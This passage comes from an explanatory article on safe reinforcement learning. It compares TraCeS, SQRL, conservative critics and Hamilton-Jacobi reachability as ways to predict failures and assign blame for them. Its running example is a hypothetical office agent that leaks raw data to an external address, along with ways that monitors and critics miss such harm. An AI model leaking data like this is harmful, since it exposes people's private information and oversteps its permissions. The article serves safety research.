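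Mou and colleagues measured the share of problems that a model solved at least once in 16 attempts, averaged over five maths benchmarks. S-trace scored 1.8 percentage points higher than GRPO with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 6.2 points higher with a 4-billion-parameter model, and the answers were shorter. An earlier trace method, GRPO(λ), came within 0.9 points of S-trace on the larger model. Choosing the tokens at random instead of by uncertainty lowered the larger model's average from 64.7 to 61.1 percent, which suggests that the selection matters.

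With an 8-billion-parameter model, S-trace averaged 49.2 percent on three harder benchmarks, against 46.6 for GRPO. S-trace scored 15 points higher than GRPO on the 2025 problems of the AIME, an American maths competition, but 11 points lower on the 2024 problems.

In all of these experiments, the reward is for correct maths. If a developer used S-trace to penalise unsafe actions, the selection rule would tend to leave out mistakes the agent makes out of habit. An agent that opens the raw records 99 percent of the time is hardly uncertain about doing so, so this step would probably get no extra blame for what followed.

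### Turning a verdict into step costs

Tracing a failure requires a cost at a known step. If people have only judged runs acceptable or unacceptable, a method has to learn the step costs from those verdicts. TraCeS, the method of Low and colleagues, does this without being given the rule or how much bad behaviour the rule allows. It assumes that violations are irreversible.

A neural network reads a run one step at a time, keeping a summary of what has happened so far. It estimates the probability that the run has not yet violated the rule, as a product with one factor per step:

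P(no violation by step t) = p₀ · p₁ · … · pₜ

Each factor lies between 0 and 1, so multiplying by it can only lower the probability that no violation has occurred or leave it unchanged. A factor near 1 means the step made little difference, and a factor near 0 means it made a violation much more likely. The training data contains only verdicts on whole runs or on their opening parts, and the network adjusts the factors until their products match these verdicts.

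The cost of a step is then −log p. A factor of 1 gives a cost of 0, a factor of 0.5 gives 0.69 and a factor of 0.01 gives 4.6. Taking logarithms turns the product of the factors into a sum of costs, which existing methods for constrained reinforcement learning can use.

One difficulty remains. The developer wants a certain share d of runs to be acceptable, which means that the average of the products should be at least d. A constrained Markov decision process limits the average of a sum instead. Jensen's inequality connects the two: the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. The developer's requirement therefore holds whenever

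E[Σₜ −log pₜ] ≤ −log d

This is an ordinary budget constraint. For d = 0.9, the setting in the main experiments, the budget is 0.105.

The new constraint is stricter than the original, sometimes much stricter. Suppose the network gives every leaking run a probability of 0.01 and every safe run a probability of 1. Each leaking run then adds 4.6 to the total, so the office agent stays within an average budget of 0.105 per run only if it leaks in at most 2.3 percent of runs, whereas the developer allowed up to 10 percent. The stricter constraint is safer if the network's estimates are right, but it may rule out some useful behaviour. Low and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between the two constraints that shrinks as the predicted probabilities become less variable, though they acknowledge that it can be very loose for long runs.

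As the policy changes, its runs stop resembling the ones people have already judged, so TraCeS keeps collecting new verdicts. It selects the runs whose estimated total cost is most uncertain relative to the size of the estimate. With 1,000 labelled runs per task, this kept average costs within the limit on all 12 tasks described below, while selecting runs at random did so on 10.

### Three ways to divide the same leak

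Two methods are closely related to TraCeS. RLSF, the method from *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, also learns step costs from verdicts on runs, but it needs the limit on the total cost as an input. RUDDER (Arjona-Medina et al., 2019), a form of *return decomposition*, redistributes a delayed reward over the steps. A network predicts the final total from the run so far, and each step receives the change it causes in that prediction.

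If RUDDER's predictions for the office agent were perfect, these changes would equal the TD errors given earlier, which were 0.15, 0.2, 0.5 and 0. They add up to 0.85, and the other 0.15 is the risk before the agent acted. The table shows how each method would divide the blame for the failed run.

| Step | TD(λ), after one run | RUDDER, perfect predictions | TraCeS, perfect fit to whole-run verdicts |
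|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the raw records | 21% | 18% | 0 |
| Copying the data | 24% | 24% | 0 |
| Picking the external address | 26% | 59% | 100%, split in any way with the step below |
| Leaving the queue | 29% | 0 | See above |

TraCeS assigns no blame to opening or copying because both also occur in the acceptable run in which the agent sends the raw data to an internal list. The factors of that run have to multiply to 1, so each must be 1. The low factor therefore has to fall on the last two steps, which always occur together, so the verdicts can't show how to divide it between them.

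The methods disagree because RUDDER predicts how the run will end, while TraCeS estimates the probability that a violation has already happened, and opening a file is not yet a violation.

Early steps can still receive blame later in training. TraCeS passes its costs to PPO-Lagrangian, a standard constrained reinforcement learning method, which learns values for them and carries TD errors back to earlier steps with a λ of 0.95. So even if TraCeS puts the cost on the external address, PPO-Lagrangian can still teach the agent that opening the raw records tends to lead to that step.

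### Results on simulated robots

Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on 12 simulated tasks. In four, a robot had to run as fast as possible without exceeding a speed limit. In another four it had to circle an area while staying within boundaries, and in the rest it had to run down an avenue between safety boundaries. Each step that broke the rule carried a penalty of 1, and a run became unacceptable when its total penalty passed 25. TraCeS never saw the penalties or the limit of 25. A simple baseline, which didn't see them either, learned a penalty for each step and a limit at the same time.

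| Method | Told in advance | Tasks with average cost within 25 | Labelled runs per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | Costs and limit | 7 of 12 | None |
| RLSF | Limit | 7 of 8 | 3,244 to 15,227 |
| Simple baseline | Nothing | 5 of 12 | 6,000 or 12,000 |
| TraCeS | Nothing | 12 of 12 | 2,627 to 8,832 |

TraCeS used fewer labelled runs than the baseline on 10 of the 12 tasks, and fewer than RLSF on six of the eight that RLSF supports. It also earned more reward than RLSF on six of those eight. RLSF was often far more cautious, with average costs below 3 on four tasks. The baseline may have done poorly partly because adding the same amount to the total cost and to the limit leaves its predictions unchanged, so many combinations of cost and limit fit the verdicts equally well.

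These results are good, but the main experiments don't quite test learning from one verdict per run. Each labelled run came with a verdict every 5 or 20 steps, so a run of 1,000 steps had 50. An annotator could work out all 50 from about six judgments by halving the search interval each time. With a single verdict at the end of each run and 5,000 labelled runs, TraCeS stayed within the limit on only two of four tasks, and on one of the others its average cost was 50.8.

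The label counts also exclude the existing dataset on which the researchers first trained the network. When they skipped that stage on four tasks, costs stayed within the limit but the robots earned less reward. The table reports average cost, whereas TraCeS is designed to make a given share of runs acceptable. On one task the average was 24.7, so many individual runs could have gone over 25.

Wrong verdicts hurt performance more as their share grew. Three of four tasks stayed within the limit with 10 percent of the labels flipped, but only one did with 20 percent flipped.

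A small study used a person's verdicts instead of simulated ones. The annotator watched a two-legged robot called HalfCheetah and marked whether it fell within 150 steps in each run. Training used 100 labelled runs and was repeated three times from different starting points. TraCeS then kept the robot upright in 67 percent of test runs, compared with 50 percent for RLSF and 33 percent for the baseline. Each method had only 30 test runs, so the lead over RLSF was five runs.

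### Steps that mark a bad run and steps that cause it

The method learns from differences between accepted and rejected runs, so it may assign cost to steps that accompany a violation without causing it. Low and colleagues describe the steps with low factors as "disproportionately associated with rejected trajectories". Suppose the office agent adds a legal disclaimer whenever it sends raw data outside the company, and never otherwise. The disclaimer then appears in every leaking run and in no safe one, so TraCeS could assign the entire cost to the disclaimer and still make no wrong predictions.

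Further training may correct this mistake. If the agent learns to drop the disclaimer but keeps leaking data, people reject the new runs too, and the network has to move the penalty elsewhere when it trains on them. Each change in the policy is therefore a rough test of the current explanation for the failure. An investigator with a fixed archive can't generate new runs to test an explanation this way.

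Low and colleagues also checked whether the method assigns costs to the right steps. Steps with a true cost of zero received inferred costs well below the average, which is evidence against the worst version of the objection, at least on these tasks. Inferred costs were highest around the step at which the total passed 25. This result is harder to interpret, because every offending step before that point added the same amount to the total, and leaving out any one of them would have delayed the violation. A method that concentrates blame on the last offending step identifies when the total passed the limit but understates how much the earlier ones contributed.

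Low and colleagues present their costs as stand-ins that are useful for controlling a policy, and say that the method does not aim to uniquely recover the hidden true costs. They also expect the method to have more trouble telling behaviour that signals a problem from incidental behaviour when verdicts are further apart, because each rejected stretch then has fewer acceptable stretches nearby for comparison. When they gave a verdict every 100 steps instead of every 20, with 1,000 labelled runs per task, average costs rose above the limit on two of four tasks.

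## Training a critic that predicts failure

The methods that spread a cost over a recorded run work only after the run ends. A safety critic estimates the risk of each action before the agent takes it, so a developer can use the estimate both to block actions and, later, to assign blame. The critic is usually a neural network, and Q(s, a) is the risk it predicts for action a in state s.

Developers train a critic in a loop:

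1. Let the agent act, and record its runs, including some that fail.
2. Fit Q to the record with a Bellman equation, so that the risk of each action matches the risk of what comes next.
3. Mask actions whose risk is above a threshold, so that the agent cannot choose them, or penalise the agent for choosing them.
4. Record new runs with the changed agent and fit Q again, because the risk of an action depends on what the agent does afterwards.

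For the office agent, a perfect critic would output 0.3 for opening the raw records, 0.5 for copying the data, 1 for picking the external address, and 0 for the three safe alternatives.

### SQRL: practising where failure is cheap

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, introduced a method of this kind called SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning). They start from the observation that a robot's failures are easy to recognise, while the conditions that lead to them are hard to write down. SQRL needs only an indicator I(s), which is 1 if the robot has fallen or dropped its object and 0 otherwise. The critic's equation is

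Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

In a failure state, Q is 1. In any other state, it is the average risk at the next step, multiplied by the discount factor γ. Training reduces the squared difference between the network's estimate of Q and this target value. A delayed copy of the network estimates the next-step risk, so that the target doesn't shift with every update.

SQRL has two phases. *Pre-training* happens where failures are tolerable, such as in a simulator. The robot learns an easier version of the task while the critic learns from its falls. The robot favours actions whose estimated risk is just below the threshold ε, because these best help the critic locate the boundary between safe and unsafe actions.

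*Fine-tuning* is on the real task, with a mask on the policy π:

π̄(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) if Q(s, a) ≤ ε, and 0 otherwise

A robot has too many possible actions to check them all, so the program draws several candidates from π and discards those whose predicted risk is above ε. It then picks among the rest, giving preference to those more probable under π. If every candidate's risk is above ε, it takes the least risky one. Srinivasan and colleagues noticed that these fallback actions usually steadied the robot but limited the reward it could collect for the rest of the run.

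With a mask alone, the underlying policy could keep proposing dangerous actions. SQRL therefore also adds ν · (ε − Q(s, a)) to the reward. The weight ν grows while the average risk of the proposed actions is above ε and shrinks while it is below.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL on three simulated tasks. In the first, an agent had to reach a goal by crossing a narrow bridge between two lava pits or taking a longer way round. Every method learned to reach the goal, but only SQRL was safe while learning, with a fall rate of about 1 percent. In the second, a four-legged robot practised walking at 0.3 metres per second and then had to learn to walk at 0.4. The robot fell about 5 percent of the time with SQRL, and about three times as often with the same learning algorithm but no critic. In the third, a five-fingered hand had to turn a cube further than it had in practice. The hand dropped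 the cube least often with SQRL, but earned more reward with the version without a critic.

The threshold controlled how much risk the agent took. With ε at 0.05, the lava agent took the long way round, and with ε at 0.2 it crossed the bridge.

Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that the masked policy's discounted probability of failure stays below ε, though only under strong assumptions. The critic must be exact, and the practice data must cover every state and action of the real task. Every state that isn't yet a failure must offer a safe action. Any step that can end in failure must do so with probability above ε. The office agent violates the safe-action assumption at s3, where the queued message has not leaked yet but no action can stop it from leaking.

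### Whose later behaviour the critic should assume

The risk of an action depends on who acts next. The figures of 0.3, 0.5 and 1 assume that the office agent keeps behaving as usual. A mask based on these figures, with a threshold of 0.1, blocks the agent from opening the raw records.

Now suppose the critic takes into account that the mask will apply later as well. The mask blocks the external address, so a draft with raw data can only go to the internal list. Opening and copying then carry no risk, and the mask allows both. The agent can do more useful work this way, but its safety rests on the critic being right about one action at s2. (If the critic instead assumed the worst possible later choices, all three actions would have a risk of 1.)

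Srinivasan and colleagues argue for a critic that assumes the masked policy will choose the later actions, because the record contains runs from early, reckless versions of the agent, and a careful action looks dangerous if reckless ones followed it. Suppose half of the recorded visits to s2 come from an early agent that always picked the external address. In the record, copying the data leads to a leak 75 percent of the time, although the current agent would leak only 50 percent of the time. SQRL therefore trains the critic on a small store of recent runs by the masked policy.

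However, the implementation departs from the theory by recording runs with the masked policy but drawing the next action a′ in the Bellman equation from the unmasked one. Early in training, the critic predicts that most actions will fail, so a mask based on it would reject most safe actions. The resulting critic's outputs are not exactly the failure probabilities of either policy.

The choice of policy also changes which decision gets the blame. If the critic assumes the mask, it attributes the entire leak to the external address, because nothing before it was dangerous.

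### How far ahead to look

The table shows how discounting changes what SQRL's equation gives for the office agent's usual behaviour.

| Action | No discount | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the raw records | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Copying the data | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| Picking the external address | 1 | 0.81 | 0.49 |

With γ = 0.9, the risk at s0 falls from 0.15 to about 0.098. (The figure of 0.11 given earlier charges the cost on the step into F. SQRL counts the failure on arrival, which adds one more factor of 0.9.)

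In most of the experiments, Srinivasan and colleagues used γ = 0.7 and a threshold of 0.1. At these settings, the office agent could open the raw records but not copy them. An action certain to lead to failure seven steps later would still be allowed, because 0.7⁷ is about 0.08, which is below the threshold. The walking robot's runs lasted up to 500 steps, so a threshold of 0.1 did not limit its chance of falling in a run to 10 percent. They used the discount to limit how far back the signal from a failure travels, and tuned it together with the threshold during pre-training.

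Discounting lowers an estimated probability, so it makes an agent too bold when the critic predicts failure and too cautious when it predicts success. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the probability of reaching a goal without a violation on the way. A fixed discount made the estimates too conservative, and a correction factor significantly reduced the error.

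Another option is to drop the discount and predict failure within a fixed number of steps. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) label a state unsafe if the robot fails within the next H steps. They tested several horizons on a simulated four-legged robot that had trained on flat ground and then faced stronger pushes and uneven terrain. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, worked best. With 50 steps, the critic was harder to train and often too cautious, which lowered the robot's reward and sometimes its success rate.

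### Whether to overestimate the risk

A critic that is right on average can still be dangerous. An agent that looks for the most rewarding action below the threshold will tend to find actions whose risk the critic underestimates. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, therefore make their critic overestimate on purpose. They train it to minimise

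α · (E_record[Q(s, a)] − E_policy[Q(s, a)]) + ½ · E[(Q(s, a) − target)²]

The squared term is the usual Bellman error. The other term raises Q for actions that the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions in the record. When the policy's choices match the record, these effects cancel. The overestimate is therefore largest for actions that the agent now favours but has rarely tried.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the chance of failure after each update is at most

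χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γ · ε_C/(1 − γ)²

Here χ is the tolerated chance of failure, ζ is the sampling error and Δ is the average overestimate. δ limits how much the policy may change in one update, and ε_C is the largest average change in risk that the new policy causes in any state.

With the experiments' settings, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the last term is about 1,400 times ε_C. A bound on a probability is useless if it exceeds 1, so this one is informative only if ε_C is very small or the overestimate cancels the last term. To cancel it in the worst case, Δ would have to exceed 28, but two probabilities can differ by at most 1, so the support for the method comes from its experimental results.

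On five simulated tasks, in which robots had to avoid traps, push blocks or walk, the method reduced failures during training by up to 50 percent compared with earlier safe-exploration methods, while earning similar or higher reward. But the agent still failed quite often early in training, even with the tolerated chance of failure set to zero, because the critic had not yet learned to predict failure accurately. Performance was nearly the same with α at 0.05, 0.5 and 5, so the experiments give little guidance on how much overestimation is useful.

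A critic that overestimates risk too much stops the agent from working. If the office agent's critic added 0.2 to every risk and the threshold were 0.1, the mask would block even the aggregate data. Bharadhwaj and colleagues limit this problem by drawing at most 100 candidate actions and then taking the least risky, even if its estimated risk is above the threshold.

A critic can also be made cautious by its initial assumption. In *SCPO* (Mhamed and Gu, 2023), the critic treats every state as unsafe until the agent's runs show otherwise. It predicts the probability that a run stays safe, and SCPO multiplies the reward for each action by this probability instead of masking the action. For example, if the critic predicted a 70 percent chance of staying safe after opening the raw records, that action would keep 70 percent of its reward.

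That may not deter the agent enough. In one of Mhamed and Gu's examples, an action breaks the safety rule half the time but earns so much reward that the agent still prefers it when that reward is halved. They therefore raise the probability to a power k. With k = 4, the agent in that example chooses the safe action, and opening the raw records would keep only 24 percent of its reward. SCPO also subtracts a penalty for unsafe actions, since otherwise an agent whose every action looked unsafe would have nothing to learn from. On four tasks with a simulated ball, it incurred lower safety penalties during training than four other safe-learning methods, with a similar final reward on most tasks.

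### Judging the state or the action

A critic that takes only the state as input outputs 0.5 at s2, whichever address the agent is about to pick. To compare the addresses, the developer also needs a model that predicts which state each action leads to.

Ju and colleagues compared the two designs. Their state-only critic scores the next state, as predicted by a physics simulator, while their state-action critic scores the proposed action directly. In both designs, a *shield* then changes the action just enough to keep the predicted safety from dropping too fast.

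With strong pushes on uneven ground, the state-action critic did better than the state-only critic because the simulator's predictions no longer matched what happened to the robot. In one run, the predicted safety score fell to about 0.5 while the state the robot actually reached scored close to 1, and the shield corrected actions unnecessarily. With random noise in the robot's actions, the state-action critic was slightly better when noise was low, but the state-only critic was better when noise was frequent. Ju and colleagues attribute this to the state-action critic's direct dependence on the action.

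The state-action critic is also more useful for assigning blame. With state values alone, an investigator can see that the risk rose between two steps, but not whether the agent's action or chance raised it.

### From predictions to blame

The *advantage* of an action is the difference between its risk and the average risk in that state under the policy:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

When costs replace rewards, a positive advantage is bad. Each action in the office example leads to only one state, so the advantages in the failed run equal the temporal-difference errors given earlier: 0.15, 0.2 and 0.5.

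Suppose the company adds a mail gateway that blocks one outgoing message in ten at random. A message in the queue now leaks with probability 0.9, and the risk at every earlier step also falls by a tenth. The table divides a leak that happens despite the gateway among the decisions that led to it.

| Share of the leak | No gateway | With gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Risk before the agent acts | 0.15 | 0.135 |
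| Opening the raw records | 0.15 | 0.135 |
| Copying the data | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Picking the external address | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Chance | 0 | 0.10 |
| Total | 1 | 1 |

Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, show why the total is always right. They treat the randomness of the environment as the actions of an imaginary second agent, nature, which has its own advantage at each step:

B = c + V(s′) − Q(s, a)

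This is the difference between how things turned out after the action and how they would turn out on average. When the gateway lets the message through, B is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Adding A and B for one step cancels Q(s, a) and leaves c + V(s′) − V(s). When these are added up over the whole run, every value between the start and the end appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the total cost and the starting value remain, so without discounting

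total cost = V(s0) + sum of A + sum of B

If the gateway blocks the message, nature's share is −0.9 and the total is 0, but the agent's three actions get the same blame as when the data leaks. If the critic is accurate, an investigator can therefore learn as much about the agent's choices from a near miss as from a leak.

A correct total doesn't show that the critic is accurate, because the intermediate values cancel in the sum whatever they are. If a critic wrongly estimates the risk at s1 as 0.05 instead of 0.3, opening the raw records gets a blame of −0.1, as if it had made the leak less likely, and copying the data gets 0.45. The agent's shares still add up to 0.85.

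A risky action also gets an advantage near zero if the agent almost always takes it. If the agent opened the raw records 99 percent of the time, the risk at s0 would be 0.297 and opening them would have an advantage of only 0.003. Almost all of the blame for that step would move into the starting risk. An investigator who wants to judge the habit should compare the action with a specific alternative, such as opening the aggregate data, which gives a difference of 0.3 however often the agent opens the raw records.

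Pan and Schölkopf describe the advantage as the causal effect of an action, which requires the state to include everything that matters. Their later paper, *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), extends the identity to agents that see only part of their situation by replacing each state with the history of the agent's observations and actions. Nature's share then includes the effect of facts the agent could not see. If the office agent opened a file labelled "aggregate" and it turned out to contain names, the increase in risk would count as chance. That is reasonable for judging the agent, but a company would still want to know who mislabelled the file.

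### How critics go wrong

Failures can be too rare for a critic to learn from. If one run in a thousand leaks, a critic that always outputs 0 classifies 99.9 percent of runs correctly, so a developer has to check for missed failures and late warnings to notice the fault. The fault can also develop during training, because a better agent fails less often and the critic may lose its ability to recognize failures. Ju and colleagues therefore keep unsafe examples in a separate store and draw 80 percent of each training batch from it.

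On flat ground, the critic gave an average of 30 steps' warning, compared with 12 for SafeFall, an earlier predictor of falls. It missed 8 percent of unsafe episodes, compared with 17 percent for SafeFall. (The paper calls these misses "false positives", the reverse of the usual term.) The paper also reports an accuracy of only about 62 percent for each method, which doesn't fit with the critic's low rates of misses and false alarms, so the comparison of warning times is more informative than the error rates.

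A critic has to estimate the risk of situations missing from its data. If an estimate is too low, the agent may try the action and fail, and the failure corrects the estimate. An estimate that is too high can last indefinitely, because the mask keeps the agent from trying the action. For example, if the office agent's critic wrongly gave the aggregate data a risk of 0.4, the agent would stop opening the file, and no new run would show that it was safe.

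Underestimates of risk show up as a burst of failures after the agent changes its behaviour or moves to a new environment, while overestimates are easy to overlook because they show up as actions the agent never takes. Training several critics from different starting points and checking where they disagree can help find both errors. Ju and colleagues train five critics and rely on the more pessimistic predictions. Disagreement among the critics rose in unfamiliar situations, often just as the predicted safety dropped sharply. But critics trained on the same data can make the same mistake.

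**Poor calibration.** A critic is calibrated if, among all the actions it scores at 0.3, about 30 percent lead to a violation. Many critics are poorly calibrated. *EigenSafe* (2025) criticises two common kinds, based on reachability analysis and on barrier functions, because their scores don't correspond to the actual probability of staying safe. This can make an agent needlessly cautious. Drawing most training examples from failures has a similar effect, because failure is then far more common in the training data than in practice.

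Poor calibration matters less for masking than for blame. If a critic halved every risk estimate, it would still rank the office agent's actions correctly, and halving the threshold would give the same mask. But the three actions would get 0.075, 0.1 and 0.25 of the blame. In the version without a gateway, the step out of the queue would get another 0.5 as "chance", although that step is deterministic.

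Developers can check the critic by averaging nature's shares after a given action over many runs. If the critic is calibrated, the average approaches zero. If the average stays positive, the critic is underestimating the risk after that action, and some of what it attributes to bad luck is due to the agent.

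## Finding the last point at which harm could be avoided

When a draft contains raw data, a critic that assumes the office agent will behave as usual estimates a 0.5 risk of a leak. That figure reflects the agent's habits, since it could have chosen the internal list every time. *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability*, a method from control engineering, considers only what the agent could do. It identifies the states from which a violation follows whatever the agent does. The agent's last chance to avoid the harm is when it chooses the action that first leads into one of those states.

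### The best outcome still available

The method starts from a safety margin h(s), which is positive while a state is safe and negative once it is unsafe. The value V(s) is the lowest margin on the rest of the run, provided the agent acts as well as possible from s onwards. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, give the rule as

V(s) = min{h(s), maxₐ V(s′)}

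where s′ is the state that action a leads to. V(s) is therefore the smaller of the margin at s and the best value among its successors. A negative V means that the violation has already happened or that no action can prevent it. The states with negative V make up the *backward reachable set*. (The method's name comes from a differential equation that gives the same values for systems that move continuously in time.)

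Suppose a robot is driving towards a wall at 3 metres per step and can reduce its speed by 1 metre per step at each step. If it brakes at once, it travels 2 metres, then 1 metre, and stops. From 3.5 metres away, it stops half a metre short of the wall, so V is 0.5. From 2.5 metres away, its margin is still +2.5, but V is −0.5 because even full braking would carry it half a metre too far.

A leak has no natural margin, so we set the margin to +1 before the leak and −1 at it. In s0, s1 and s2 the agent can still choose the internal list, so V is +1. In s3 the only possible successor is the leak, so V is −1. Choosing the external address is the only action in the failed run that lowers V, so it gets all the blame, and s3 is the point of no return. This agrees with the last preventable step that Gu and colleagues ask a model to label, but here we calculate it.

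The critic divided the blame among all three choices because it estimated risk under the agent's usual policy. If a fault made the agent pick the external address every time, the critic would give s2 a risk of 1, but V would stay at +1 because the internal list would still be available. V is therefore better for judging whether a replacement policy could still avoid harm, while the critic is better for predicting what this agent will do. Training on V alone would also leave the agent's safety dependent on the choice of address, as would training on a critic that estimates risk with the mask applied.

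### When something works against the agent

Wind, ice or another driver can also affect what happens next. Engineers call these influences disturbances, and the cautious version of the rule assumes that they do their worst:

V(s) = min{h(s), maxₐ min_d V(s′)}

The agent picks an action, and the disturbance d then produces the worst possible result. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use a definition of this kind for cars that have to swerve around an obstacle on a slippery road. Their margin combines the gap to the obstacle with a limit on the car's stability, because a swerve that misses the obstacle can still make the car spin. They estimated the values from recordings of real vehicles in extreme manoeuvres and used them as a cost in training. In simulations and on a real vehicle, their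 policy reached the goal more often and kept larger margins than the alternatives.

Suppose the office's mail program can swap an internal address for an external one after the agent has made its choice. The agent can then no longer guarantee a safe ending from s2, so V(s2) falls to −1. The point of no return moves back one state, and copying the data becomes the action to blame.

The cautious rule gives this answer even if the program makes the swap once in a million messages. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) describes an alternative for random environments, which is to compute the lowest probability of a violation that any policy can achieve. The last column of the table shows this probability for a mail program that swaps one internal address in five.

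| State | Usual policy: chance of a leak | Best policy: V | Best policy, worst-case swaps: V | Best policy, one swap in five: chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | 0.15 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| s1 | 0.3 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| s2 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 | 0.2 |
| s3 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

By the figures in the last column, copying the data accounts for 0.2 of the leak and the external address for 0.8.

### Why learning needs a discount

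Engineers traditionally compute V by dividing the possible states into a grid and solving the equation for every cell. Ganai and colleagues report that this has been practical only for systems with at most six state variables, because the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables. If each variable is divided into 100 intervals, six variables give a trillion cells. Reinforcement learning can instead estimate V from recorded steps, and their survey lists learned versions of V for systems with up to 112 variables.

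But a learner that applies the rule repeatedly may never find the right answer. For example, if a parked robot has a margin of +1 and its only action is to stay where it is, its equation is V = min{1, V}, which is true for every V up to 1. A learner whose first guess is −1 will get −1 from every update and never discover that the robot is safe.

A discount removes the false solutions by making the update a *contraction*. This means that if two learners start from different estimates, each update shrinks the largest difference between them to at most γ times its previous size. Both therefore approach the same solution, whatever they started from. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, introduced the discounted equation that much later work uses:

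V(s) = (1 − γ) · h(s) + γ · min{h(s), maxₐ V(s′)}

In *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021) interpret γ as the probability that the run continues. With probability 1 − γ it ends immediately, and only the current margin counts. The parked robot's equation becomes V = (1 − γ) + γ · min{1, V}, and its only solution is V = 1.

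### How certain harm comes to look safe

The current margin makes the equation learnable, but it also makes the values too high. Take a state from which a leak is certain in n steps. At the leak itself V is −1. One step earlier, with γ = 0.9, it is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8, and one step before that it is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−0.8) = −0.62. In general,

Vₙ = 1 − 2γⁿ

This is positive whenever γⁿ is below one half. With γ = 0.9, certain harm therefore counts as safe if it is seven or more steps away. The threshold is 69 steps with γ = 0.99 and 693 steps with γ = 0.999.

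In the original office example, s3 is one step from the leak, so its value is −0.8 and the blame stays on the same action. Suppose instead that messages spend ten steps in the queue and nobody can cancel them. When the message enters the queue, V is 1 − 2 × 0.9¹⁰, or about +0.30, and it first turns negative when six steps remain. A monitor that watched the sign of V would raise the alarm four steps late. An investigator who relied on that sign would place the point of no return inside the queue, where the agent makes no decisions, and would find no action to blame.

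The error is always optimistic, because the current margin is never lower than the true V and mixing it in can only raise the estimate. It is especially large when the margin drops without warning, as it does here. When the margin falls gradually, as a robot's distance from a wall does while the robot approaches, this pulls the earlier estimates down. A developer can also keep the sign correct further ahead of the failure by giving the failure a more negative margin. With −10 at the leak, the formula becomes 1 − 11γⁿ, and for γ = 0.9 the sign stays correct up to 22 steps ahead.

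### What the newer equations repair

Hsu and colleagues reverse the direction of the error by adding a goal. In their *reach-avoid* version, a state is good only if the agent can reach the goal from it without a violation, and a run that stops early counts as a failure unless the agent is already there. If the goal scores +1 and every other state −1, a doomed state gets −1 no matter how far off the harm is. But a state k steps from a safe finish gets 2γᵏ − 1, so with γ = 0.9 a harmless task looks unsafe while seven or more steps remain. Hsu and colleagues prove that their version errs only on the cautious side, so an investigator who used it would tend to place the point of no return too early. They also prove that the error vanishes as γ approaches 1.

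In July 2026, El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, proposed discounting the margin itself. A margin t steps ahead counts as γᵗ times its size, and V is the lowest of these discounted margins under the best policy. For avoiding harm, the update in its simplest form is

V(s) = min{h(s), γ · maxₐ V(s′)}

Multiplying by a positive number never changes a sign, so a state doomed in n steps gets −γⁿ, which is negative for every n. The update is still a contraction, and El-Hajj and colleagues prove that it converges to exactly these values. The disadvantage is that positive margins also shrink, falling to zero over an endless run, so every permanently safe state gets a value of 0, however close it is to danger.

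The table compares the three equations for γ = 0.9.

| Steps until a certain leak | 2019 equation | 2021 equation with a goal | July 2026 operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.80 | −1 | −0.90 |
| 6 | −0.06 | −1 | −0.53 |
| 7 | +0.04 | −1 | −0.48 |
| 20 | +0.76 | −1 | −0.12 |
| No leak ahead | +1 | Between −1 and +1, higher near the goal | 0 |

For the office agent, the July operator adds no information. Each value from the 2019 equation is 1 plus twice the July value, so a developer could keep the older equation and move the threshold from 0 to just below 1. Moving the threshold does not work when margins are graded. A robot that can stay 0.1 metres clear of a wall forever has a 2019 value of 0.1, while a robot with a margin of 1 that is certain to drop suddenly to −1 in 20 steps has a value of 0.76. Any threshold that accepts the first robot therefore also accepts the second. The July operator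 separates them by giving the first a value of 0 and the second −0.12.

Distant harm is still hard to detect with a learned approximation. If a network's estimates are off by 0.01 and γ is 0.9, they cannot reliably distinguish a leak 44 steps away from no leak. With γ = 0.99, the same problem begins at 459 steps.

El-Hajj and colleagues tested the operator on a point mass with controllable acceleration and on a car that moves at constant speed and can only steer. The learned values closely matched reference solutions, and the car's boundary between safe states and those where failure is unavoidable lined up with the undiscounted boundary. These are easy cases, with two and three state variables and a known model of the motion. The researchers leave open whether training a neural network this way always converges, and they have not yet extended the operator to disturbances or chance. *Formalizing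 the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes another fix, which adds up a running cost instead of taking a minimum. The resulting negative values also mark the backward reachable states exactly.

The operator that Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, introduced in October 2026 solves a different problem. Many systems have one policy for the task and another that takes over near danger. If the task policy keeps heading for the danger, control switches back and forth and the motion becomes jerky. Rao and colleagues train a single policy with a joint value:

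Q = (1 − γ) · min{r, h} + γ · min{r + expected next Q, Q_safe}

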